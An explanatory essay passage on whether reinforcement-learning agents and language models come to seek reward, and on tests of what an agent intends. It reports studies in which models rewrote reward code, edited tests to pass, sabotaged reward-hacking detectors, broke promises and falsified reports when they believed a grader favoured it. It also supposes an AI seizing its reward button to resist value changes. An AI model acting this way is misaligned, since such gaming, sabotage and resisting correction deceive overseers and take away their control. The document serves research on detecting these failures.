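Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. During training, however, reward changes the agent by making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

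In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever leads the system to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The system may later work out that the button produces reward. But training has never strengthened any tendency to try to get the button pressed, so the system has no particular reason to press it.

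Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, then training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Some theorems guarantee the highest possible reward, but they require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than a real one could, since a robot, for instance, would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

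Turner also draws an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim. Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world can also train an agent on imagined situations, including those where a former substitute for reward no longer works. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must learn during play what counts as success. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can then tamper with that observation.

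The two positions apply most clearly to different systems. Turner's essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. An agent that searches through possible futures and chooses the one with the highest reward is optimising that reward. The certificate describes the agent's goal if engineers build current-RF optimisation as such a planner, but it describes only what training reinforces if they train a neural network by policy gradient.

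Language models are a harder case because their pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner acknowledges that his essay does not analyse the effect of pretraining.

If Turner is right, neither a failed path test nor a certificate is enough to predict how a trained agent will behave. Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests that determine its reward but trains only on easy tasks, which it solves honestly. The design fails the path test, but the agent may still learn to program well and leave those tests alone.

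Suppose the engineers use stored tests, so the design passes, and again train the agent only on easy tasks. The agent might learn to write correct programs, or it might learn to make the tests in its folder pass, since the two always go together in training. If it learns the second goal, it may edit the tests in its folder when it later meets a task it cannot solve, even though this earns no reward.

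Including hard tasks in training would discourage the agent from editing the tests, because honest work on such tasks earns more than editing when the reward comes from stored tests. For a system that does not seek reward, the practical value of a certificate is that training does not reinforce tampering for its effect on the reward. But training can correct only the tampering that occurs during training.

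An agent's other goals can also give it a reason to tamper, and no reward design removes that reason. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, suggests that the rubbish-collecting system might seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Resisting correction counts as reward tampering, so the system would be tampering even though it does not care about reward.

### Experiments on language models

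*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early test of whether a language model that learns minor forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the mildest, the model could agree with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training. It rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, while a model without this training never did.

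The experiment showed that tampering can emerge, though rarely, without direct training on it. The model was far weaker than those of 2026, so the rate is weak evidence of how often current systems tamper.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied reward hacking in coding environments from the company's real training runs. The model first read documents about ways to exploit tests. Once it had learned to use these exploits, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

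When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it continued to exploit them, but its wider misbehaviour fell sharply. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so a causal influence diagram of the reward process would also have been the same. The models nevertheless learned to behave very differently outside the training tasks.

Neither experiment could show whether the models wanted reward. An agent that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

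Researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer loops. The other learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often they use list comprehensions. If the copies follow the grader's preference over the users', the first will use list comprehensions and the second will use loops.

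The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with another party's, because in preliminary experiments, when they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that others shared it. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise the question as a test. In one such case, a model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward it.

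To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the intended preference in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

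They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set claimed the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

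| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For one choice of programming style, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the original shifted 33 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on that exploit appears to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

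These results are good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never produces reward-seeking in language models. However, they come from a single o3 training run and mostly from short tasks, and a model that shows no shift might have failed to recall the documents. The researchers define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other goal. Following a grader's preferences is also different from tampering with the grader.

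The path test is more informative about a model that seeks reward, because such a model has reason to look for ways to raise the reward in the diagram. Its behaviour still depends on what it believes about the grader. If it wrongly believes that the grader reads the tests in the model's folder, it could edit them even if the true diagram passes the path test.

### Behavioural tests of intention

Ward and colleagues offer a way to check a trained agent directly. Applying their definition of intention, which has the same graphical criterion as the ICI, normally requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, but they also give a behavioural version that requires neither. Under this version, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy when that outcome was certain to happen anyway. Sets of outcomes are handled as in the original definition.

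If an agent in the two-action example overwrites its register, an engineer can test whether it intended to by arranging for the register to be overwritten whatever the agent does and then letting the agent adapt. Under the original rule, working and tampering would now both earn 10. If the agent tampers only when tampering earns strictly more, it switches to working, which shows that it had intended to overwrite the register.

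The same test can identify a side effect. In the three-action example, guaranteeing that the register will be overwritten does not change the reward for any action. The agent still chooses fast work, so it did not intend to overwrite the register.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Richens and Everitt support this approach by proving that an agent that adapts well to many changes must have an approximately correct causal model. Real systems meet Ward and colleagues' conditions only roughly.

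One of their examples uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers found that an agent trained on this version kept running to the end even when they placed the coin in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the right. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. Both agents were rewarded for collecting the coin, so a diagram of the reward process would not have distinguished them.

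Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4 by instructing it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. By the behavioural definition, it intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

Another case was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. But the added sentence may have made the model notice what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, the refusal would not be evidence of what the model originally intended.

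Engineers could use a similar check on a coding agent that edits its tests. They could rerun the task with a grader that passes every program, and tell the agent so. If the agent stops editing the tests, it probably edited them to get a pass. If it continues, the edits may be a side effect or serve some other purpose. As in the C-4 example, however, the message itself might change the agent's behaviour, perhaps by making it suspect that it is being evaluated. Training the agent on documents about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues do, might reduce this problem, but the training could change the agent in other ways.
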